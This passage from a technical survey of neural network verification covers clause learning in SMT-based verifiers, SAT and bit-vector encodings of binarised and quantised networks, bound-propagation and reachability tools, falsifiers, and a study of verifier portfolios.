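After ruling out a case, a solver can find which phases were responsible by relaxing their constraints. DeepCDCL (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *DEEPCDCL*), which is built on Marabou, does this with elastic filtering. It allows every phase constraint in the failed case to be violated and uses an LP solver to find the solution with the smallest total violation. The constraint with the largest violation is probably part of the conflict, so DeepCDCL enforces it strictly and solves again. Once no solution remains, the strictly enforced constraints form the clause. Ehlers used the same idea in Planet in 2017.

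This can require many linear programs for a single clause, so DeepCDCL runs the analysis on separate threads while the main search continues. Search threads put their failed cases into a shared pool. Analysis threads take only the most recent ones, shorten them, and put the resulting clauses into a second pool that every search thread reads. Some clauses arrive too late to help because the search doesn't wait for them.

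In one digit query, four short facts were enough for a proof:

1. Neuron a can't be active.
2. Neuron b can't be active while a is inactive, so b must be inactive.
3. With b inactive, neuron c can't be active.
4. Neurons a and c can't both be inactive, so there is no counterexample.

DeepCDCL visited 17 states to find this proof, compared with 179 for Marabou.

Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou, giving each tool 20 threads. DeepCDCL reserved ten of its threads for analysis. On four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a 30-minute limit, DeepCDCL proved 47 more queries than Marabou and found two more counterexamples. On 470 digit queries with an hour each, it proved only four more and found six fewer counterexamples. Marabou spreads its threads widely, so it may find a counterexample early. If DeepCDCL enters a part of the search that contains no counterexample, it stays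 there until it has proved that there is none.

The ACAS Xu result probably overstates the value of learning, because DeepCDCL also limits how often it splits the input ranges and uses simpler data structures than Marabou when it backtracks. Liu and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

### Reading the clause off a proof

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. It avoids most of this extra work by taking each clause from the proof that a case is impossible, which Marabou can already produce. The proof is a list of coefficients that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, and a constraint with coefficient zero plays no part in that contradiction.

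In the three-neuron example, with neuron 3 active and neuron 1 inactive, the contradiction is

y = a₁ + a₂ + 0.1a₃ ≤ 0 + 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 < 2.5

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three neurons' outputs. The limit of 0 on a₁ follows from the guess that neuron 1 is inactive. The other two limits follow from the input ranges alone. Neuron 3's phase appears nowhere, so the clause is simply "neuron 1 is active". If one of the limits had come from an earlier deduction, PICID would have analysed that deduction in the same way, and continued until only input ranges and guesses remained. It also tries to do without as many deductions as possible, which makes both the clause and the proof shorter.

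This study comes closest to measuring what CDCL adds to a verifier. Isac and colleagues ran PICID without parallel search and compared it with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format:

| Queries | Proved: Marabou | Proved: PICID | Counterexamples: Marabou | Counterexamples: PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 on ACAS Xu | 82 | 95 | 40 | 42 |
| 1,080 on small language networks | 202 | 246 | 578 | 620 |
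| 540 on digit classifiers | 165 | 209 | 36 | 25 |

PICID proved 22% more properties in total. On the unsatisfiable queries that every compared version of the two tools solved, it was 2.3 to 5 times as fast. The results for counterexamples are mixed, as they were for DeepCDCL. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of learned clauses, because PICID also changes how it chooses the next neuron to split, partly by using a rule from SAT solving.

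Running PICID on 16 cores raised its proof counts to 110, 263 and 215. Each core works on its own part of the query and doesn't share its clauses. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the ACAS Xu queries in an average of 76 seconds each, while single-core PICID proved 95 and averaged over ten minutes. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's lead to fast approximate bounds, which PICID doesn't use because it is hard to write detailed proofs for them.

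### Carrying clauses over to the next query

Users often ask a verifier a series of similar questions, such as whether a label stays the same for changes of up to 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. Most verifiers start from nothing each time. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the clauses from earlier queries and show when this is sound. Write X(q) for the allowed inputs of a query q and Y(q) for its forbidden outputs. Clauses from q₁ remain valid for q₂ if both queries concern the same network and

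X(q₂) ⊆ X(q₁) and Y(q₂) ⊆ Y(q₁).

The new query, q₂, is then a refinement of the old one, q₁, so any combination of phases forbidden for q₁ is also forbidden for q₂. An input with those phases that was a counterexample to q₂ would also be a counterexample to q₁, and the solver has already shown that q₁ has none with those phases.

In the two-neuron network, the clause "neuron 1 is active" remains valid if the forbidden region shrinks from y ≥ 2.5 to y ≥ 2.8, or if the input ranges become narrower. It fails if the region grows to y ≥ 1.5, because the input x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −1 gives y = 1.6 with neuron 1 inactive. A solver that kept the clause could miss this counterexample. In a search for the largest safe change to an image, a query can therefore reuse clauses only from queries that allowed larger changes.

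Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. It stores the phases that led to each dead end, and CaDiCaL checks every new search state against the stored clauses. They tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses stored per task | Times clauses pruned a case or fixed a phase, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change to a digit image (1,000 images) | 316 s, 160 solved | 234 s, 185 solved | 107 | 8.2 |
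| Checks on a spacecraft docking controller, splitting the input ranges (491 queries) | 84 s, 489 solved | 44 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest set of pixels that guarantees a traffic-sign label (70 images) | 849 pixels | 844 pixels | 92 | 2.3 |

The second task benefits most because each part of a split input range is a refinement of the whole, so every part can use all the clauses learned before the split. In the third task, many queries aren't refinements of earlier ones. The researchers excluded 930 of the 1,000 traffic-sign images from the comparison because no reusable clauses arose, and 189 docking queries because they needed no splitting. The speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.92 times therefore isolate the effect of reusing clauses well, but the 1.92 figure applies only to queries where reuse was possible.

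### Why learning may help less than in SAT solving

Modern SAT solvers depend on clause learning, but there are reasons to expect it to help less with neural networks. An output is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so a dead end may depend on a long list of phases. A clause with 16 phases forces a decision only when the current case matches 15 of them. The theory solver is also slow. A SAT solver can learn millions of clauses because it finds each dead end quickly, while a neural network verifier has to solve a linear program or compute bounds for a whole network before it can learn one. In the digit-image task, Elsaleh and colleagues stored only about a hundred clauses per image.

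But slow theory calls also make each avoided call more valuable, and a SAT solver can check a few hundred clauses in almost no time. This may be why an average of 1.7 uses per task was enough to halve the running time in the docking queries. Fixing a single phase near the top of the search can remove thousands of states below it.

Zhou and colleagues raise a different objection, which concerns how solvers use the clauses. A SAT solver can do nothing with "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active" until it has made one of the two inactive. Their method, BICCOS, which is part of α,β-CROWN, turns the clause into a linear inequality:

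δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1

Here δ is the 0/1 variable from the mixed-integer encoding. The inequality rules out some fractional values the relaxed problem allows, so it can tighten the bounds even when the solver has not split on either neuron.

BICCOS shortens its clauses by trial and error. It ranks the phases by how much each improved the bound, drops the least useful ones, and recomputes the bound to check that the case still closes. It also examines cases with few fixed phases first, because these give the shortest clauses. Zhou and colleagues compared the basic version with the same GPU-based search without learned clauses:

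| Networks | Proved without learned clauses | Proved with them | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (CNN-A-Adv) | 71.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Small-photograph classifier (CNN-B-Adv) | 47.5% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 59.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifiers | 67.5% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

It proved more queries in all ten sets tested, by between 1.5 and 7 percentage points. So learning from dead ends helps a fast modern verifier, though the gain is modest compared with NeuralSAT's gains from stabilisation and parallel search. Inequalities from a general-purpose MILP solver were sometimes better on small networks. They brought no improvement on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers, which have 14 to 32 million parameters and are too large for the MILP solver.

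## Pure SAT and bit-level encodings for binarised and quantised networks

A clause-learning verifier for ReLU networks still needs a linear program or a bound computation to refute each combination of phases. Binarised neural networks avoid this step because their weights and neuron outputs can only be +1 or −1. The whole network is therefore a formula over true/false variables, and a SAT solver can settle a query by itself. Engineers want such networks for small devices. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports savings of up to 58 times in computing time and 32 times in memory, with some loss of accuracy.

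### One neuron as clauses

A binarised neuron multiplies each input by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs the sign of the total, with 0 counting as positive. Take three inputs with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of zero:

y = sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

Read +1 as true and −1 as false. The first term is +1 if x₁ is true, the second if x₂ is true, and the third if x₃ is false. If k of the three terms are +1, the total is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 0 only when k is 2 or 3. So y is true exactly when at least two of "x₁", "x₂" and "not x₃" hold. Six clauses express this:

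- not y, or x₁, or x₂
- not y, or x₁, or not x₃
- not y, or x₂, or not x₃
- y, or not x₁, or not x₂
- y, or not x₁, or x₃
- y, or not x₂, or x₃

The first three prevent any two conditions from both failing when y is true. The last three make y true whenever any two conditions hold.

If k of a neuron's n inputs contribute +1 and the rest contribute −1, the total is 2k − n. A neuron that needs a total of at least C therefore outputs +1 when k is at least (n + C)/2, rounded up. This is a cardinality constraint, which requires at least a given number of a set of conditions to hold.

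Trained networks usually also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each total with real-valued constants before the sign function. The encoding stays exact because rescaling only moves the threshold C, or reverses the inequality if the scale is negative, and the translator can round C because each total is a whole number. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) give an example where x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. To their knowledge, theirs was the first exact Boolean encoding used to verify a deep network.

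### Counting with fewer clauses

Listing combinations works only for tiny neurons. To state that at least 50 of 100 conditions hold, every set of 51 conditions needs its own clause, which makes about 10²⁹ clauses. A sequential counter avoids this by adding variables that keep a running count. Let r(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i conditions l₁, l₂, … hold. Then

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1))

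because the first i conditions contain j true ones if the first i − 1 already did, or if they contained j − 1 and the new one is true. For the three-input neuron this gives:

| Conditions counted | At least one holds | At least two hold |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | false |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ or x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁, x₂, not x₃ | not needed | (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₃ and (x₁ or x₂)) |

The last entry is y. Each new variable requires at most four clauses, so the 100-input neuron needs at most 5,000 new variables and 20,000 clauses.

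The output layer has no sign function and produces whole-number scores. Comparing two scores again requires counting, but only over the inputs whose weights differ between the two scores, because the other inputs cancel out.

### The first experiments

Narodytska's group trained networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on three sets of digit images. For 200 correctly classified images from each set, they tested whether changing each pixel by at most one brightness step could change the label. Each query had a five-minute time limit. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses.

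| Images | Network accuracy | Solved by integer programming (of 200) | Solved by SAT | Solved by SAT in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 95.7% | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| Rotated digits | 71% | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Digits on a photographic background | 70% | 143 | 191 | 191 |

The two-part method uses one solver for the first layers and another for the remaining layers. The first finds a set of neuron outputs that some allowed image can produce, and the second checks whether these can lead to a wrong label. If they can't, the second identifies which outputs were responsible and the first excludes that combination from then on, which is clause learning at the level of whole layers. The method was faster on average than plain SAT on most of the tests, though it didn't always solve more of them.

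On the digits with photographic backgrounds, plain SAT proved 138 images robust for changes of one step, 20 for three steps and 3 for five. Part of this drop occurred because larger changes permit more counterexamples, but the number of unanswered queries also rose from 9 to 96.

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues independently worked on the same problem in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), using tools from chip design. They converted the network and the property into a circuit whose single output is true only for a counterexample, then converted the circuit into clauses. Their main improvement was to share counting between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on 40 of their inputs, the circuit can compute the count over those 40 once and use it for both. Finding the best way to share is NP-hard, so they used a greedy search.

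Their queries asked whether any image could score highly for two classes at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". Nothing tied the image to a real photograph, so a counterexample could be visual noise. The solver ran on 16 threads with a limit of 90 minutes:

| Network | Score required for both classes | Answer | Time without sharing | Time with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | 30% | image found | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
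| | 60% | image found | timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| | 90% | proved impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 layers of 500 | 40% | image found | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| | 60% | none | timeout | timeout |
| | 95% | proved impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 layers of 1,000 | 40% | image found | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

As in Ehlers's tests on ReLU networks, the hardest queries lie near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable. The claim that the method scales to thousands of neurons needs qualifying, because every query in the table for the largest network had a counterexample. The experiment therefore includes no proof that a property holds for a network of that size.

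Cheng's group also proved that verifying binarised networks is NP-complete. The reduction from 3-SAT is simpler than the one for ReLU networks. A neuron that takes the three literals of a clause as inputs and has a bias of 2 outputs +1 exactly when the clause is true, and the reduction doesn't have to rule out fractional inputs because binarised networks don't allow them.

### Solvers that count, and networks trained for them

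Even with sequential counters, the formula for a few hundred neurons can have millions of clauses. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided this translation into clauses by extending a SAT solver to handle cardinality constraints directly. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps a running count of true and false conditions for each neuron. In the three-input example, if y is true and x₁ is false, the solver deduces from the count that x₂ must be true and x₃ false. If x₁ and x₂ are both true, y must be true whatever x₃ is. Clause learning works as usual because each deduction has a short list of reasons.

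In tests, MiniSatCS was on average 40 times as fast as three other solvers (MiniSat, Z3 and RoundingSat), with speedups ranging from 1.35 to about 5,100 times.

Changes in training made a larger difference. Researchers had already set many weights to zero to make networks easier to verify, but the usual method put most of the zeros in the large fully connected layers. In one small convolutional network, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of the weights in the first layer were. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each nonzero weight appears in many constraints. Jia and Rinard spread the zeros more evenly across the layers. In larger networks they also penalised high thresholds, because the solver can determine the output of a neuron that tests whether at most three conditions hold as soon as four of them do.

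| Change in training | Network | Mean solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread zeros | small, digits | 756 s → 0.002 s | 97.6% → 97.4% |
| Low thresholds, in addition | large, digits | 2,443 s → 0.005 s | 98.9% → 96.3% |
| Low thresholds, in addition | large, small photographs | 206 s → 0.009 s | 53.9% → 35.2% |

These times are averages over 40 images, with a limit of one hour per query. Some queries on each of the three slow networks reached that limit, so their average times are underestimates. The faster networks were only slightly less accurate than the slow ones on digits, but a third less accurate on photographs.

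Jia and Rinard compared their networks with ReLU networks of the same shape that another group had trained to be easy to verify. Verifying Jia and Rinard's networks was 338 to 2,441 times as fast, including the time to build the formula. For the large digit network with brightness changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), a query took 0.11 seconds, compared with 157 seconds for the ReLU network.

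They describe the verified accuracy, the share of images with a correct label and a robustness proof, as comparable in most cases. That description is generous, because the ReLU networks had higher verified accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 20 percentage points. In the other two, the ReLU networks' verifier timed out on 24% and 5% of the images, which lowers their verified accuracy whether or not those images are robust.

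Some of the speed also comes from rounding the inputs. The binarised networks round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, which was 0.61 for digits. That leaves at most three brightness levels, and a black pixel brightened by 0.3 still rounds to black. Most of a digit image is black, so most pixels stay the same after rounding. The proofs are valid because the rounding is part of the network, but the solver has far fewer inputs to consider than a ReLU verifier does.

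Exact answers are especially useful for these networks because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives attacks little information. After a standard form of adversarial training, one network kept 22.8% accuracy on photographs under a gradient attack, but the solver showed that its accuracy under the best possible attack was 11.1%. Jia and Rinard's training method narrowed the gap, with 24.7% accuracy under the gradient attack and 20.1% under the best possible attack.

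A newer solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, also counts natively and writes a proof that a separate program can check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, found it about twice as fast as MiniSatCS, which doesn't produce proofs. One difference is that its learned clauses are shorter. If a neuron's threshold is 50 and 70 conditions are true, MiniSatCS lists all 70 as the reason for a conflict, and CryptoMiniSat-BNN lists only 50. They compared it on 125 unsatisfiable robustness queries with two solvers that read translated versions of the constraints, with limits of 500 seconds each for solving and checking:

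| Solver | Solved (of 125) | Solved, with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, using clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, using linear inequalities over 0/1 variables | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN, using cardinality constraints | 125 | 124 |

During development, the checker also exposed a bug that ordinary testing had missed. When the new solver rewrote a constraint for a false output, it did not update which literals it was tracking.

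With true/false inputs, a solver can be used to count counterexamples as well as find one. The count distinguishes a network with three counterexamples among a billion nearby inputs from one with half a billion, although both fail a robustness query. Yang's group estimates the count by adding random constraints that each rule out about half of the remaining solutions. If n solutions are left after m such constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of 960 queries, compared with 41 for the same method working from clauses.

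### General verifiers on binarised networks

Pure SAT requires every part of the network to be binarised. Many designs keep some ordinary layers to preserve accuracy, and Amir's group extended Marabou to handle these partly binarised networks. They treat the sign function as another constraint with two phases, one where z ≥ 0 and the output is 1, and one where z < 0 and the output is −1. A linear program can't express the strict inequality z < 0, so the solver uses z ≤ −ε for a small ε.

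The first test network was fully binarised except for its first layer. It had six blocks with 220 neurons in total and classified digits with 90% accuracy. Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries on eight cores, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. When it divided the work by halving input ranges instead of splitting on phases, it solved only 218, as one would expect with 784 inputs. The mix of queries was strange, though, because half of them allowed brightness changes of 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which permits any image.

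The second was a small convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing with 71% accuracy and had max-pooling between its binarised layers. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. It proved 138 properties in an average of 9 seconds each, but took an average of 22 minutes to find each of the 65 counterexamples. Amir's group left a comparison with SAT solvers to future work.

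In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) tested a third approach, mixed integer programming, on digit classification and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. They concluded that faster verification may justify the added difficulty of training a binarised network.

Results were much less encouraging on a 2026 competition benchmark of 45 queries about binarised networks that classify traffic signs. The best tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. The 13 entrants that Ladner and colleagues list are general verifiers, so these results don't measure how well dedicated SAT encodings perform.

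The shape of the sign function may explain the missing proofs. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −0.01 and 5, so the neuron is almost stable. For a ReLU, the triangle relaxation overstates the output by at most 0.01. For the sign function, even the tightest relaxation with the same bounds allows any output between −1 and 1 when z = 0. Tighter bounds therefore gain almost nothing until they fix the neuron's phase, and the fast bound computations that work best on ReLU networks are much less useful here. Amir's results are consistent with this, since switching off either of Marabou's two relaxation-based steps slightly increased the number of queries it solved.

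### Networks with small integers

Binarised networks remain uncommon. It is much more usual to quantise a trained network, which means storing its weights and neuron outputs as small integers, often of 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite Tesla's Autopilot hardware as an example. They describe each neuron in three steps:

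1. Add up the weighted inputs and the bias, in whole numbers.
2. Divide by a power of two and round down.
3. Replace negative results by 0, and results above the largest allowed value by that value.

The second step can change the answer to a query. Suppose a neuron computes a = x/2 from a whole number x between 0 and 7, and the output is y = x − 2a. In real arithmetic y is always 0, so a verifier can prove that y never reaches 1. But if a is rounded down to a whole number, y is 1 for every odd x. For example, x = 3 gives a = 1 and y = 1. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network for which a property holds or fails depending on the number of bits, and they saw the same effect in practical networks. A proof that a property holds for the real-valued network therefore doesn't guarantee that it holds for the quantised one.

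Rounding is also hard for the methods that work for ReLUs. A ReLU has two linear pieces, so a solver splits it at most once. A neuron with an 8-bit output has 256 flat pieces, and in the worst case a solver based on linear programming has to consider each one separately.

Giacobbe's group instead used bit-vectors, an SMT theory in which each variable has a fixed number of bits and arithmetic works as it does in a processor. Solvers typically translate such formulas into clauses, using circuits for addition and multiplication, and pass them to a SAT solver. The encoding needs enough bits to hold intermediate results. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers can take 16 bits, and adding 100 such products takes another 7. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers greatly slowed the solver Bitwuzla, so its encoding adds up the positive and negative parts separately and subtracts once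 at the end.

Giacobbe's group reordered the sums, which let them verify small networks. Henzinger and colleagues then made the formulas smaller by removing redundant bits and by first computing each neuron's range, which settles some values in advance and shows how many bits the others need. These steps made verification up to a thousand times as fast on two robustness benchmarks. *QVIP* (2022) instead uses integer programming, which can express rounding by requiring a whole number a with a ≤ z/2ᵏ < a + 1.

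### How hard the bit-level problem is

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that this hardness explains why tools for quantised networks lag behind those for ReLU networks.

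The proof depends on how the query specifies the size of its numbers, so the result explains less than it seems to. The number of bits is written in binary, so a short query can describe a neuron whose value has a billion bits, and the proof uses such values to store whole truth tables. Nothing similar can happen in an 8-bit network. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, so the search for one is in NP, as it is for ReLU networks. The staircase better explains the gap in practice.

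Floating-point networks are even harder to encode exactly. The quantised neuron above rounds once, after the sum, whereas a floating-point neuron generally rounds after each multiplication and each addition, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. A neuron with 100 inputs involves about 200 roundings. A software verifier that reads the network as program code must reproduce these roundings too. In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues called exact methods for floating-point networks extremely inefficient and said this was why research had focused on real-valued networks.

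## Other kinds of verifier, and evidence that no single one is always fastest

Besides SMT and SAT solvers, a meta-solver can call programs that come from mathematical optimisation, the set-based analysis of control systems and research on attacking neural networks. These programs give different kinds of answer and slow down on different queries, so running more than one of them might help.

A general-purpose MILP solver such as Gurobi takes the encoding with one 0/1 variable per unstable ReLU and returns a counterexample or reports that none exists. When maximising an output, it returns the exact maximum, or an upper bound if it runs out of time. It is quick on small networks with tight bounds and sometimes beats specialised tools there. It stalls on large networks because it has to solve a linear program at almost every step, and linear-programming solvers gain little from a GPU.

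### Branch and bound with bound propagation

α,β-CROWN replaces most of these linear programs with calculations that a GPU can do for many cases at once. It builds on CROWN, the two-line analysis that Marabou also uses. The line above each unstable ReLU is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The line below it is a ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, until only the inputs remain.

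A network with three ReLUs shows what α does. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The largest possible y is 1, and outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. The first two ReLUs are at most (x₁ + 1)/2 and (x₂ + 1)/2. The third has a minus sign, so an upper bound on y needs its lower line, α(x₁ + x₂). Together they give

y ≤ 1 + (½ − α)(x₁ + x₂)

Since x₁ + x₂ can be anything from −2 to 2, both α = 0 and α = 1 give a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. With α = ½ the bound is 1, which proves it without a split. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient steps, much as in training.

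Suppose the solver had kept α = 0 and split on the third neuron instead. In the inactive case, the bound is y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is still 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. That input doesn't belong to this case, which requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, but plain bound propagation has no way to use the requirement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, added it with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In this case −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

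y ≤ 1 + (½ − β)(x₁ + x₂)

With β = ½, the bound is 1 and the case closes. The active case works the same way with the sign reversed. Without β, the bound would have stayed at 2 in both cases, so splitting would not have helped.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop after a few gradient steps and remain sound. If the phases chosen so far contradict one another, larger multipliers can push the bound down without limit, so the solver can also rule out that case. With the best α and β, the bound equals the one a linear-programming solver would find from the same neuron bounds. Wang and colleagues report that their search was up to a thousand times as fast as one using linear programs.

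The method returns a proof or a counterexample, or a valid bound if it stops early. It handles large convolutional networks well but stalls when it needs too many splits. One cause is that most implementations compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the start, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the split constraints to shrink the input ranges instead. If two inputs each lie between −1 and 1 and a case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, neither input can exceed 0, so only a quarter of the original square remains. In one example, updating the stored bounds for the smaller region took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. A second, tighter procedure improves each neuron's bounds directly. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten simplex steps, took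 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy. On some benchmarks the number of cases fell by up to 96%.

Some queries remain hard even for networks trained to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such image classifiers in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 queries overall and on 14% of those for the worst network.

### Reachability with zonotopes and star sets

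Reachability tools compute a set that contains every output the allowed inputs can produce, working layer by layer, and check whether it touches the forbidden region. PyRAT and CORA describe these sets as zonotopes, in which each value is a constant plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. In the two-neuron network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the two inputs are already such symbols. Each z lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. The tool writes the output as z/2 + ½ plus half of a new symbol e. Adding the two outputs gives

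y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as for the triangle relaxation. The lower limit is loose, since y is never negative.

nnenum and NNV use star sets, which add linear constraints on the symbols. These allow an exact analysis. At each unstable ReLU the tool cuts the set in two where z = 0 and carries both pieces forward, so the number of pieces can double each time. NNV leaves this until last. It first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries two approximations, and analyses the network exactly only if both fail. The exact analysis can return the complete set of counterexamples, which no other method described here does.

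Reachability is often quick when the network has few inputs. On one ACAS Xu query in 2026, nnenum took 1.0 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.4, though NNV took 98. On a set of classifiers for small images, with an average time limit of 30 seconds, nnenum proved 21 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 25, but nnenum found only 1 counterexample while α,β-CROWN found 127. An approximate output set can show that a violation may exist without showing which input causes it.

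### Falsifiers

A falsifier only looks for counterexamples. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed input and calculates how the output would change if each input value changed slightly. It then changes the input by a small step to move the output towards the forbidden region, moves any input value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit, and repeats.

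Suppose the two-neuron network must not output 2 or more. If the attack starts at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, both neurons are active and y = 2x₁, so it raises x₁ until it reaches a counterexample at x₁ = 1. If it starts at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.1, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0 everywhere nearby, so the attack has no direction to follow and has to start again elsewhere.

Such a simple search finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find them, found 1,007 in the regular track of the 2026 competition, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. But on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from PGD, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

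A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists. SobolBox nevertheless returns "unsatisfiable" when the output range it has estimated from samples does not overlap the forbidden region. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so a meta-solver would have to treat them as "unknown".

### What branch and bound and DPLL(T) remember

Branch and bound and DPLL(T) both search over phases, but they keep different records. Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, each with a bound that shows how far it is from a proof. It can work on many cases at once and in any order, which suits a GPU, but it keeps nothing from the cases it closes. A DPLL(T) solver normally follows one sequence of guesses at a time and keeps conflict clauses from the cases it has closed. However, a theory solver that returns only "possible" or "impossible" doesn't show which open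 case looks most promising.

The bounds help find counterexamples. Classic branch and bound takes open cases in the order it created them. Oliva, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, gives priority to cases whose relaxed version violates the property by a wide margin, and to cases with more splits, where the relaxation is closer to the real network. On 690 queries it was up to 80 times as fast as existing tools, with the largest gains on queries that had a counterexample. Proofs benefit less because the search has to close every case whatever the order.

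The two designs have also borrowed from each other, as NeuralSAT's parallel search and BICCOS's learned clauses show.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), Matthias König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn tested whether a single method is best on every query. The paper is also a chapter of König (2025), *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for digits and 38 for small photographs. For 100 images per network, they asked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.012 could alter the label.

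Five of the eight verifiers ran on a single processor core and three ran on a GPU, and each had an hour per query. All used their default settings, because the researchers wanted to know what an ordinary user could expect. In VNN-COMP, by contrast, developers can adapt their tools to each benchmark in advance.

Counting solved queries doesn't show whether two verifiers solve the same ones, so the study used two further measures. The marginal contribution of a verifier is the number of queries that the whole group would lose without it. The Shapley value is the average number of queries a verifier adds when the group forms one member at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. Here is an example with ten queries:

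| Solver | Queries solved | Number solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 8 | 1 | 4.33 |
| B | 1 to 7 | 7 | 0 | 3.33 |
| C | 1 and 9 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |

Three solvers can join in six orders. B adds nothing in the three orders where A comes before it. It adds 7 queries in the two orders where it comes first, and 6 when only C comes before it, because C has already solved query 1. B's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, 20/6, or about 3.33. The three solvers' Shapley values add up to 9, the number of queries that at least one solver can solve.

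B has a high Shapley value even though A makes it redundant. C solves only two queries, but adding it improves a portfolio that already contains A, while adding B does not. Marginal contribution, by contrast, can undervalue useful solvers. If two identical solvers were the only ones to solve a hundred queries, both would score zero.

These are the results for ReLU networks, with 2,500 queries for each type of image. The researchers calculated both measures separately for the CPU and GPU groups:

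| Verifier | Digits: solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Photographs: solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
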